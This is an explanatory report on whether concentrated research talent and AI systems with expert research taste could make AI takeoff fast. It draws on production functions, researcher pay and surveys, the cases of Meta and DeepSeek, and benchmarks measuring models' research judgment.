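# Talent concentration and serial speed-up as drivers of fast AI takeoff

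## What drives AI progress, and what a fast takeoff would be

Takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months, or a year or two. This is thought possible because AI research is itself intellectual work, so a system good enough at intellectual work can help make its successor. To some extent this already happens. According to the *Technical primer* published by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, AI agents inside AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Handing these tasks to AI is called automation of AI research.

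There are three main arguments that automation would make takeoff fast. The first is that a few exceptional researchers may account for much of the field's progress. If so, running many copies of AI systems as good as they are would matter a great deal. The second is that AI systems doing research can run in large numbers and think faster than humans. The third is that a single advance may remove whatever is holding progress back. Judging any of these arguments requires knowing something about the inputs to AI progress and how they combine.

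### Takeoff and timelines

Writers set very different thresholds for a "fast" takeoff. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Most of what people now call a fast takeoff would be moderate on that scale. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano preferred a definition based on the world economy, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, considered a slow takeoff more likely, because someone would first build a slightly worse version of a very powerful system, and that version would already transform the world. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now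 expects very rapid progress very soon.

Takeoff speed is separate from the timeline, which is forecasters' term for when human-level AI will arrive. Two people may expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do the intellectual work people do) in 2028, while one expects superintelligence in 2029 and the other in 2045. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is about takeoff speed, now that short timelines to AGI are common even among people who aren't worried. The classic definition of takeoff speed is the time from AGI to superintelligence, but Cotra finds both terms hard to define and suggests a measure based on progress in the physical world. It is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each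 calendar year if AI automated all their intellectual work.

The AI Futures Project models both when takeoff will start and how fast it will be. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland put the median date for full automation of coding at mid-2032. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of that milestone and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. The date has not held up well. By November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than automated coding, to arrive in 2027 unless the companies deliberately slowed down. They cited new evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. The start date and speed of takeoff are therefore distinct but not independent, because whatever makes takeoff fast can start to work before AI matches human researchers and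 so bring the start date forward.

### Compute, algorithms and data

A training run produces an AI system by using many chips to adjust the system's internal parameters until it performs well. The computing power used in the run is called training compute, and more of it generally produces a more capable system. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet GPT-3 could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent. A company can get more training compute by spending more money or by buying better chips.

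Software covers nearly everything else, including the network's architecture, the training method, the selection of data, and the prompts and tools around the finished model. Researchers can roughly measure one part of software progress, called algorithmic progress, which means getting the same capability from less computing power. Between 2012 and 2019, the training compute required for a fixed level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 44, or a halving every 16 months. For language models from 2012 to 2023, the research institute Epoch estimated a halving about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Forethought's estimate is about 6 months, which allows for improvements that come after the main training run. Forethought also holds that new capabilities have mattered more than efficiency, but nobody has a good unit for measuring new capabilities.

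Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company trains its next model on four times the compute, and its methods have become four times as efficient (a year's progress at Forethought's rate), effective compute has risen sixteenfold. This measure allows a system that improved through more chips to be compared with one that improved through better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead uses the term for the amount of research that AI systems can supply, which he counts in researcher-equivalents.

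Researchers have to test their ideas for better algorithms, commonly on small models first, and the computing power for these tests is called experiment compute. Tadepalli distinguishes training and experiments from a third use of chips, which is running finished models, including any that work as researchers. All three uses can draw on the same hardware, so a company that devotes most of its chips to running a large number of AI researchers has few left to test their ideas.

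Data's role is harder to determine. For lack of a better assumption, the AI Futures Project assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, though Lifland moved his forecast dates later partly because it might not. Labor can relieve some of the data shortage. At a workshop described in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an employee of a leading AI company said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

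### Research labor: quality, number and speed

Research labor is the thinking, coding and planning that go into AI research, whether people or AI systems do it. Toner and colleagues divide it by the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, find bugs and assemble datasets. The scientists' work depends heavily on research taste, which is skill at choosing worthwhile problems and experiments and interpreting the results. The division matters because automation has gone furthest in engineering.

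The easiest way to measure research labor is to count researchers, as Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) do for several decades of American data in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. They note that pay in the relevant occupations has kept a constant premium over the average wage since 1970, which suggests that the average researcher's quality has been stable and can be treated as a constant factor. This is reasonable for a long historical series, but less so when the question is whether AI systems can replace particular people. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If only total effort counted, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. By the same reasoning, any number of copies of a mediocre AI researcher might fail to match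 a good one.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument does not depend on how the machine is better, and in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three possibilities. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system, and it does best on problems that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent,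 so it can do tasks that people in practice cannot.

Research labor can likewise grow in quality, number, and speed. The argument from talent concerns quality, meaning how much more the best researchers contribute than ordinary ones, and what would follow if the best were as easy to copy as software. The second argument concerns number and speed. These are not interchangeable, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts (the parallelization exponent, λ, expresses how much), whereas a researcher who works at double speed can still build each step on the one before. The argument about bottlenecks concerns whatever limits the use of labor once it is plentiful, which is usually thought to be compute for experiments.

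### How labor and compute combine

Economists describe the relation between inputs and results with a production function. The simplest one for AI research is

progress = labor^a × compute^b

where labor and experiment compute stand for multiples of their present amounts, and progress for the resulting multiple of the present pace. This is a Cobb–Douglas function. Take a = b = 0.5, and suppose that AI multiplies research labor by ten while compute stays fixed. Progress is then 10^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 3.2 times as fast. An algorithmic efficiency that used to double every six months would double in a little under two. A tenfold gain in pace would take a hundred times the labor, or else ten times the labor and ten times the compute together.

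The results depend heavily on the exponents, which have only been estimated roughly. Douglas and Verstyuk use a standard result from economics: if managers combine inputs in the best proportions and pay market rates, each input's exponent equals its share of revenue. Payroll accounts for about 80% of value added in American research and development organizations, so they set a at 0.8 and b at 0.2. The fit to history is fair. Computing power doubled about every two years while AI papers and patents doubled about every ten, roughly as an exponent of 0.2 would predict, but performance on AI benchmarks rose considerably faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses labor's share of spending and estimates an exponent of 0.7 for cognitive labor in research generally. Ten times the labor would give 6.3 times the progress with an exponent of 0.8, and 5 times with an exponent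 of 0.7.

People who work at AI companies may instead think that compute matters more than labor. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the program would go about five times faster with ten times the compute. That implies b = 0.7. If the two exponents sum to one, a = 0.3, and ten times the labor only doubles the pace. An offhand guess is weak evidence, but spending shares across all American research are not obviously better, because AI companies spend a much larger share of their budgets on chips.

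A Cobb–Douglas function also has a built-in optimism that no choice of exponents removes. However scarce compute is, more labor always helps, and by the same proportion each time: with a = 0.5, every further hundredfold increase in labor brings another tenfold gain. Nobody has observed research with a thousand times the labor and no more equipment, so this is an extrapolation far outside experience. A constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, CES for short, leaves the matter open. It has one additional number, the elasticity of substitution (σ), for how easily more of one input makes up for too little of the other. At one extreme labor and compute are perfect substitutes, and enough clever thinking can stand in for any experiment. At the other they are strict complements, like left and right shoes, and extra labor is worth nothing without extra compute to go with it. Cobb–Douglas is the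 special case σ = 1. With equal weights on the two inputs, the function is

progress = (0.5 × labor^ρ + 0.5 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

and on fixed compute it gives the following multiples of the present pace.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 |
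| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 500 |

The three cases above zero differ by a factor of about three with ten times the labor, and by a factor of 250 with a thousand times the labor. When σ is below 1, there is a ceiling that adding labor cannot raise.

The row for 0.5 can be illustrated by a project that spends half its time on researchers' work and half waiting for experiments to finish. Even if the researchers' work took no time, the project would still take half as long as before, so automating that work could at most double its speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Toner and colleagues use it in one of their automation scenarios, though there the bottleneck is research work that AI cannot do rather than a lack of chips. Tadepalli likewise treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks still reserved for people eventually hold back the rest. The right value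 of σ for labor and compute is disputed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that the two are good substitutes under one way of setting up the estimate and strong complements under another.

The same function shows why relieving a bottleneck could speed up progress so much. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a discovery lets every experiment run on a quarter of the computing power, which is equivalent to having four times the compute. With today's research labor, progress becomes 1.6 times as fast. With a thousand times the labor, the same discovery raises progress from 2 to 8 times the present pace, because it puts to use labor that was idle for lack of compute. These figures don't account for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out. That effect, which is measured by the returns to software research, r, determines whether a faster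 pace can sustain itself.

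## How much the best human researchers add

The production functions above treat researchers as largely interchangeable, but the people who run AI companies don't hire that way. After Meta released its Llama 4 models to a lukewarm reception in April 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, for advice. Wang replied with a long memo. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg recalled its first principle as being that Meta did not need many people and that "talent density is the thing that matters".

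The argument behind the memo is that an AI company has far more ideas than it can test, because each test at a realistic scale takes a great many chips. Someone therefore has to choose which ideas to test. If a few people have much better research taste than everyone else, a company that lets them choose learns more from each experiment and improves its models faster on the same hardware. Some researchers have a reputation for succeeding at "yolo runs", training runs that change many things at once based on intuition, where most people would have to test the changes one by one. Gathering such people in one company, or giving them a larger share of its chips, should bring superhuman AI closer, as should building AI systems with the judgment of the best researchers.

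The argument requires that the best researchers be much more able than their colleagues, so that progress would have been much slower if ordinary staff had made the decisions in their place with the same chips. This is easily confused with the claim that a small group produces most of the progress, which could be true even if the group were only slightly better than its colleagues, provided that the company let it run most of the experiments. Nobody has compared the best researchers with ordinary staff under the same conditions, so all the evidence is indirect.

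### What pay shows

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that, as of May 2026, a postdoctoral researcher earned about $50,000 a year, most researchers at the leading companies around $1 million, and a superstar more than $30 million. The superstar figure comes from news reports, including some that Meta offered $100 million to researchers at OpenAI. At $30 million, a superstar costs as much as 30 colleagues or 600 postdocs.

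If companies paid people in proportion to their ability, these figures would directly measure the gap in ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, cite salary differences as one reason to think that the best researchers at AI companies choose experiments much better than the median ones do. Epoch AI responds that we should expect very large differences in pay even if the superstars are only slightly better.

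The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It arises when one person's work can reach a very large market and buyers can't make up for lower quality with greater quantity. A plumber serves one household at a time, so a slightly better plumber can charge only slightly more. A singer can reach a huge audience at once, and two concerts by someone else don't make up for missing a favorite singer. American wage data fit the pattern. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4.

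AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, and a handful of models serve them all, so a single improvement reaches everyone. Suppose that a model brings in $20 billion a year, and that one researcher's choices make it half a percent more valuable than the next candidate's would have. The difference is worth $100 million a year to the company, although colleagues might hardly notice the gap in ability. The companies also think they are in a race for a much larger prize, so they will pay more for any small edge. They are also paying for more than research ability, since top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run, and many of them manage teams. The companies may also misjudge how much quality matters.

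To show why hiring more researchers doesn't replace hiring better ones, Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two. The superstar is only one and a half times as productive, but all the very good researchers get the same two insights, so hiring more of them doesn't produce the third. If that third insight is worth $50 million, the company should be willing to pay nearly $50 million extra for the superstar.

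This example depends on the very good researchers all finding the same insights. Suppose instead that the ten experiments hold three insights, and that each very good researcher has an independent two-in-three chance of spotting each one. One researcher still finds two on average, but two together find 2.7 and three find 2.9, which nearly eliminates the superstar's advantage. Real colleagues fall somewhere between these cases, because they have read the same papers and share many assumptions but also argue with each other. Companies will pay one person what would hire thirty, which suggests that they think their researchers' blind spots overlap a good deal.

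The best researchers may really be much more able than the rest, because research draws on several skills, such as inventing algorithms, engineering, and coordinating large numbers of chips. If the effects of these skills multiply, someone who is 1.5 times as good as the median at each of four skills is about five times as productive. Epoch AI notes that this would produce a pay distribution with a few very high earners, just as the superstar effect does. The pay figures are therefore compatible with the best researcher being 1.5 times as good as the median or many times as good. The size of the gap matters for takeoff because simulating a top researcher is worth much more than simulating an average one only if the gap is large. However, Epoch AI doubts that people who expect an intelligence explosion rest much of their case on this.

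### What researchers estimate

The most direct evidence is a survey with eight respondents. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best people rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 beforehand. For research taste alone, leaving engineering skill aside, the median answer was 3.25 times.

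Both figures compare two imaginary companies. Real companies don't consist only of median researchers, and they already benefit from their best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a real company is halfway between the two in multiplicative terms, so they estimate its gain from an all-star staff as the square root of 6.25, or 2.5 times, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 5. Using 6.25 for a real company would therefore overstate their estimate by a factor of 2.5. The same method gives a gain of about 1.8 times for research taste.

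The survey's eight respondents were friends of the forecasters, not a representative sample, and nobody can answer its question from experience. Answers to such questions can also be inconsistent. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe interviews in which five current and former employees of leading companies considered a different hypothetical speed-up. Their direct estimates of its size averaged about 5 times, but their separate estimates for its components multiplied out to about 14 times. The survey is best read as showing that some insiders believe the gap is several-fold rather than a hundredfold.

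The AI Futures Project later built unequal taste into its forecasting model. Whether improving taste can make takeoff accelerate by itself in the model depends partly on how much more value the top researchers get from each experiment than the median researcher does. The model assumes that taste is lognormally distributed, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by the same factor. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median taste, which makes the factor 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.5. The project's survey of 12 people gives the lognormal assumption some support, because the answers imply much the same factor per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top.

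One can work out from the curve how much of the total taste belongs to the best researchers.

| Group | Taste at the group's lower edge (median = 1) | Share of all researchers' taste |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.7 | 20% |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 3% |
| Top 0.1% | 3.7 | 0.4% |

If the top tenth of researchers have a fifth of the total research taste, research is far from being done almost entirely by a few people. For the top tenth to have half of the total, the researcher at the 99.9th percentile would have to be about 50 times as good as the median researcher.

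A researcher's taste matters only in proportion to the experiments they control, and companies don't divide experiments equally. Suppose that people at the 99.9th percentile, whose taste is 3.7 times the median, choose half of a company's experiments and the rest of the staff choose the other half. The average taste across the whole distribution is 1.09 times the median, so the best people produce 3.7 / (3.7 + 1.09), or 77%, of the value. A few people can therefore produce most of the progress even though they are only 3.7 times as good as the median.

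The more a company already relies on its best researchers to choose experiments, the less it gains from hiring more people like them. Raising every researcher to the 99.9th percentile would multiply the value of the company's research by 3.4 if experiments were shared out equally, but by only 1.5 if the best researchers already chose half of them. The AI Futures Project's model omits this effect because it takes a plain average over researchers.

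### Stars in other sciences

Scientific papers are distributed far more unequally among researchers than taste is in the project's curve. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted publications in chemistry and physics and found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every hundred authors with a single paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If nobody publishes more than a hundred papers, Lotka's law implies that the 6% of authors with ten or more write 45% of the papers.

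These counts are an unreliable measure of differences in ability. Two equally able scientists can end up with very different publication records, because one who has a few early successes gets students, money and equipment, and publishes more as a result.

*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, avoids part of this problem by studying the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. Such a death removes the star without changing the coauthors' own abilities. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The loss depended more on how close their subjects were to the star's than on whether they had worked in the same place, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas. The loss adds up when a star has dozens of coauthors, but it is small compared with the gaps in publication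 counts, and it doesn't include the work that the stars themselves would have done.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that after a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field but outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The stars had apparently been discouraging competition while they were alive, whether or not they meant to. An AI company that lets a few people with strong views control its experiments could have the same problem, although a company finds out that its models are falling behind sooner than an academic field finds out that its research is.

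### Meta and DeepSeek

Meta acted on Wang's advice. It paid more than $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI and brought in Wang to run a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, describes what followed as "a complete talent reboot". Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the unit's first model on April 8, 2026, and three more releases in the series followed within five months. The latest, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, which the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) notes that the model ranked behind only two Anthropic models and ahead of all of OpenAI's. Only selected partners had access to the version that earned the score. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, the unit's first model that the company itself calls frontier-class.

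Meta went from an acknowledged disappointment to close behind the leader in about a year and a half with a largely new team, as a believer in talent density would have predicted. But Meta increased its computing power at the same time. Witman reports that the company expects capital expenditures of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the $72.2 billion of the year before. Meta has also kept hiring. *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that it recruited one of that AI start-up's founders in August 2026 while carrying out a three-year plan to spend over $600 billion in the United States. Because talent and computing power increased together, we can't tell from Meta's record alone how much each contributed.

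Llama 4's poor performance at least suggests that money was not enough, since Meta was already spending tens of billions of dollars a year when the model came out. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Meta replaced the team after an unusually bad result, and some recovery from that is likely whoever is in charge.

Trade secrets also make it harder to tell how much a researcher's talent adds. A researcher who moves from one leading company to another remembers which expensive experiments failed and which training methods worked. That knowledge can save the new employer months, even if the newcomer's judgment is no better than that of the person who left. These gains end once the new employer has caught up, whereas a fast takeoff requires someone to move beyond what any company already knows.

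The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of a small team achieving a lot with few resources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites two of DeepSeek's inventions as signs of great research taste at a company with few chips. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the information about earlier text that a model has to keep in memory while it writes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a training method in which the model answers the same question several times and learns from how each answer scores against the group's average. Older methods needed a second network to estimate the expected score. Both inventions save computing power, and other developers have adopted them.

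DeepSeek had more resources than its best-known cost figure suggests. The company put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million, and said this excluded all earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI points out that experiments take up most of the compute spending at AI companies, so the excluded costs may well be larger than the reported figure.

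Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of DeepSeek's ingenuity came from talent and how much from circumstances. A company short of chips has a strong incentive to use them efficiently. The leading companies may prefer methods they know to work, because their training runs are many times as large and a failed one costs many times as much. DeepSeek publishes its methods, while the leading American companies keep most of theirs secret, so a larger team may already have made the same discoveries. The record does show that a company without the most chips can produce ideas that its richer rivals find useful, but it doesn't show how much better DeepSeek's researchers are than anyone else's.

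### A team made up only of the best

Kokotajlo and Lifland still provide the best available estimate, which is that algorithms would improve 2.5 times as fast at a company staffed only with people as good as its best. But they think about half of AI progress comes from more training compute, which better researchers do not supply. If compute grows as before, the overall pace rises to 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.75 times the present one, and three years of progress would take about 21 months. It would take 32 months at the lower end of their interval, 1.25, and 12 months at the upper end, 5.

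The middle figure may be too high. Epoch AI summarizes a model of AI research by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search for ideas independently, and each unit of effort finds new ideas at a rate proportional to how many remain. If one superstar would find 30% of the ideas currently within reach, a second would add 21% and a third about 15%. Researchers who coordinate or have different strengths would lose less to overlap.

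The speed-up also depends heavily on whether the team is made up of the best researchers or of people just like the single best one. Kokotajlo and Lifland warn that copies of one researcher would share any blind spots, and they guess that this could reduce the pace by anywhere from about 5% to more than 70%. At the bad end of that range, a speed-up of 2.5 times falls to about 0.7 times the original pace, so the company would have done better with its existing staff. A team of different people avoids the worst of this loss, although people who trained in the same few places may think more alike than they realize.

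A shortage of computing power for experiments also limits the gain, but it limits the gain from better judgment less than the gain from more researchers. In the interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, researchers at leading companies expected such a shortage to persist even with abundant labor, but still thought better experimental design and project selection could get significantly more out of the same chips.

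The supply of human researchers of this caliber is also limited. Most already work at leading companies, so Meta can usually hire one only from a competitor. Each such hire speeds up Meta but slows down the competitor, and if the competitor was ahead, it could even delay the arrival of superhuman AI.

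## AI systems with the judgment of the best researchers

Companies cannot copy their outstanding researchers. But if a company trained an AI model with the judgment of its best researcher, it could run a copy wherever someone now decides which experiment to run next, paying only for the computing power. Talent of that kind would no longer be scarce inside the company.

If a model's judgment only matches that of the best researchers, copying it brings the same gain as a staff made up entirely of top researchers, which is at most about 3.4 times on the AI Futures Project's curve for human taste. A much larger gain would require the model's judgment to keep improving past the human range. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can match expert taste, but estimates of the value of taste far above the human level still rely on extrapolation.

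### How taste saves computing power

*TastyBench* (2025), an early attempt by Parv Mahajan and two colleagues to measure research taste in language models, splits taste into two parts. Strategic taste means choosing a good problem and noticing when an odd result deserves a closer look. Tactical taste means designing experiments that separate rival explanations and interpreting ambiguous results.

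Forecasters treat research taste as a multiplier on experiment compute. Eli Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that someone with five times the research taste gets five times the value from the same experiments. Suppose that one idea in ten works, so a company that tests every idea needs ten tests per success. A researcher who can rule out 80% of the bad ideas in advance, without discarding any good ones, needs only 2.8 tests on average, one of a good idea and 1.8 of bad ones. The same compute then yields about 3.6 times as many successes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) explores this kind of saving by training small models to predict which of two untested ideas will score better on a benchmark.

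In this example, better selection can multiply the number of successes by at most ten, because even a researcher who never picked a bad idea would need one test per success. Any further gain has to come from ideas that are worth more when they succeed.

Lifland expects better taste, more than better coding, to drive any very fast takeoff. He recalls that his model gives a speed-up of roughly 15 times for unlimited coding labor with today's taste. The company could then write any program instantly, but it would have the same chips and be no better at choosing what to run on them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts less weight on taste, arguing that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may be right about strategic taste, but working out why a run broke and which fix to try first still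 takes tactical taste.

### Judging ideas on paper

The easiest way to test a model's research taste is to show it two research ideas and ask which is better. Mahajan and colleagues did this with 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning (training by reward). They ranked the papers by how fast each gathered citations over its first 15 months. They gave models a description of each paper's approach, without its results, and had them compare the papers in pairs. Leading models of late 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, were about equally bad at recovering the ranking, and longer descriptions didn't help much.

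Nobody gave human researchers the same task, so the result doesn't show that the models were worse than people. Citations also depend on how famous the authors are and how much computing power they had. Every paper in the set had been published and cited at least 20 times, so the test can't show whether a model recognizes ideas that will fail. All the savings in the example above came from recognizing such ideas.

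*TASTE*, an Anthropic benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, compares models with people at judging research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would get 77% right. The models, all released by the summer of 2026, scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, chance alone can move a score by about 10 points, so even the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was only narrowly better than guessing.

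The 77% figure depends heavily on which pairs of proposals the benchmark included. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, so Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This makes the models' low scores more striking, because the models missed differences that at least one expert found obvious. But the benchmark can't show that experts are much better than models at judging closely matched proposals, on which the experts hardly agreed with each other.

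Nobody carried out the projects, so the test treats the experts' preferences as the right answers, and a model that disagrees with them could be right. But some of the disagreement was clearly due to model error. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, and hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. Part of the gap between the models and the experts may therefore come from errors that better training or prompting could fix.

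Proposing good ideas is harder than judging them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals that six models wrote from the research literature as it stood in 2025 with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. The models chose many of the same tasks and general methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. This comparison penalizes good ideas that no human pursued, so experts also reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success, and gave the worst ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. Most of those ideas were probably not overlooked opportunities, though the experts were only predicting whether the ideas would succeed.

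### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers use much of their judgment to decide what to do next in a project already under way. Anthropic tested Claude models on such decisions, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its own researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. The models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model or the human had made the better choice. It preferred the choice of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, 64% of the time.

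Anthropic chose these moments because the human had made a mistake, which favors the models. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose badly at one decision in five, and both win rates hold for the same model, the model beats the human at 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%, or 29%, of all decisions. Researchers would have to choose badly about two-thirds of the time for the model to win half. Handing every decision to the model would probably have slowed the research, although the model could still have helped as an adviser if the researchers could tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

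The judge was also Claude, which might prefer suggestions that resemble its own. The 20% result shows that it doesn't always side with other Claude models, but it could still have a milder bias. The judge also knew where the human's choice had led, but could only imagine the outcome of the model's. This hindsight probably raised the 64%, by making untried steps look better than ones that had failed, and lowered the 20%, by making them look worse than ones that had worked. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both models faced the same moments, though each figure has a margin of error of more than 8 points.

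*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured research taste by running the experiments, which removed the need for a judge. It set eight AI research problems for 20 models and 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The models and experts could only describe experiments and interpret the results. The same separate coding agent did the programming for everyone and ran the experiments one at a time on a single chip, for up to 40 hours of computation. Each model was compared with the best expert attempt at each problem. A model that matches that attempt's final score in half the computing time counts as having twice the expert's taste.

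The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the experts' taste by this measure (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The leading models' taste had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This is the best evidence that AI systems have reached expert level in at least one part of research taste. But Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models the problems to work on, so they tested only tactical taste. They also deliberately chose problems with fast, reliable scoring, which is seldom available in research at AI companies. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's taste fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. That comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the scores. With only four problems, the drop could also be due to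 chance.

The quality of the models' final results also rose much more slowly than their taste, doubling every 14.6 months. Counting the hours saved can make a modest advantage look large, because scores tend to level off late in a project, and a slightly better method can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner without ending up far above it.

Experts were still better at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for originality and found none with a component new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, so the problems may not have required invention.

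### Taste beyond the human range

The AI Futures Model rates the research taste of AI systems on the same scale as that of people. Someone about three standard deviations above the median researcher has 3.7 times the median taste. AI systems move up this scale at a steady rate as they become more capable, and in the model, they can continue past the best human. An AI system nine standard deviations above the median would have 3.7^3, or about 50, times the median researcher's taste.

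No evidence about people can confirm that figure. The project's survey of 12 people covers roughly the first three standard deviations. If ability follows a normal curve, only about one person in nine billion billion would be nine standard deviations above the median, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. The rule that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount is a convenient description of how researchers differ, but nothing about research requires it to hold at nine standard deviations. It could fail in the example where one idea in ten is good. Perfect selection would give at most a tenfold gain, so the rest of a fiftyfold gain would have to come from much better ideas, which AI models have been worst at producing. The project's model caps taste, but the cap usually has little effect before superintelligence.

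The best humans may also be far below what is possible. No person can read every paper in the field or remember every experiment a company has run, but an AI system might. It isn't clear how much this would help with new problems. Mahajan and colleagues list as an open question whether a model's taste becomes outdated as the field moves on from the work it learned from.

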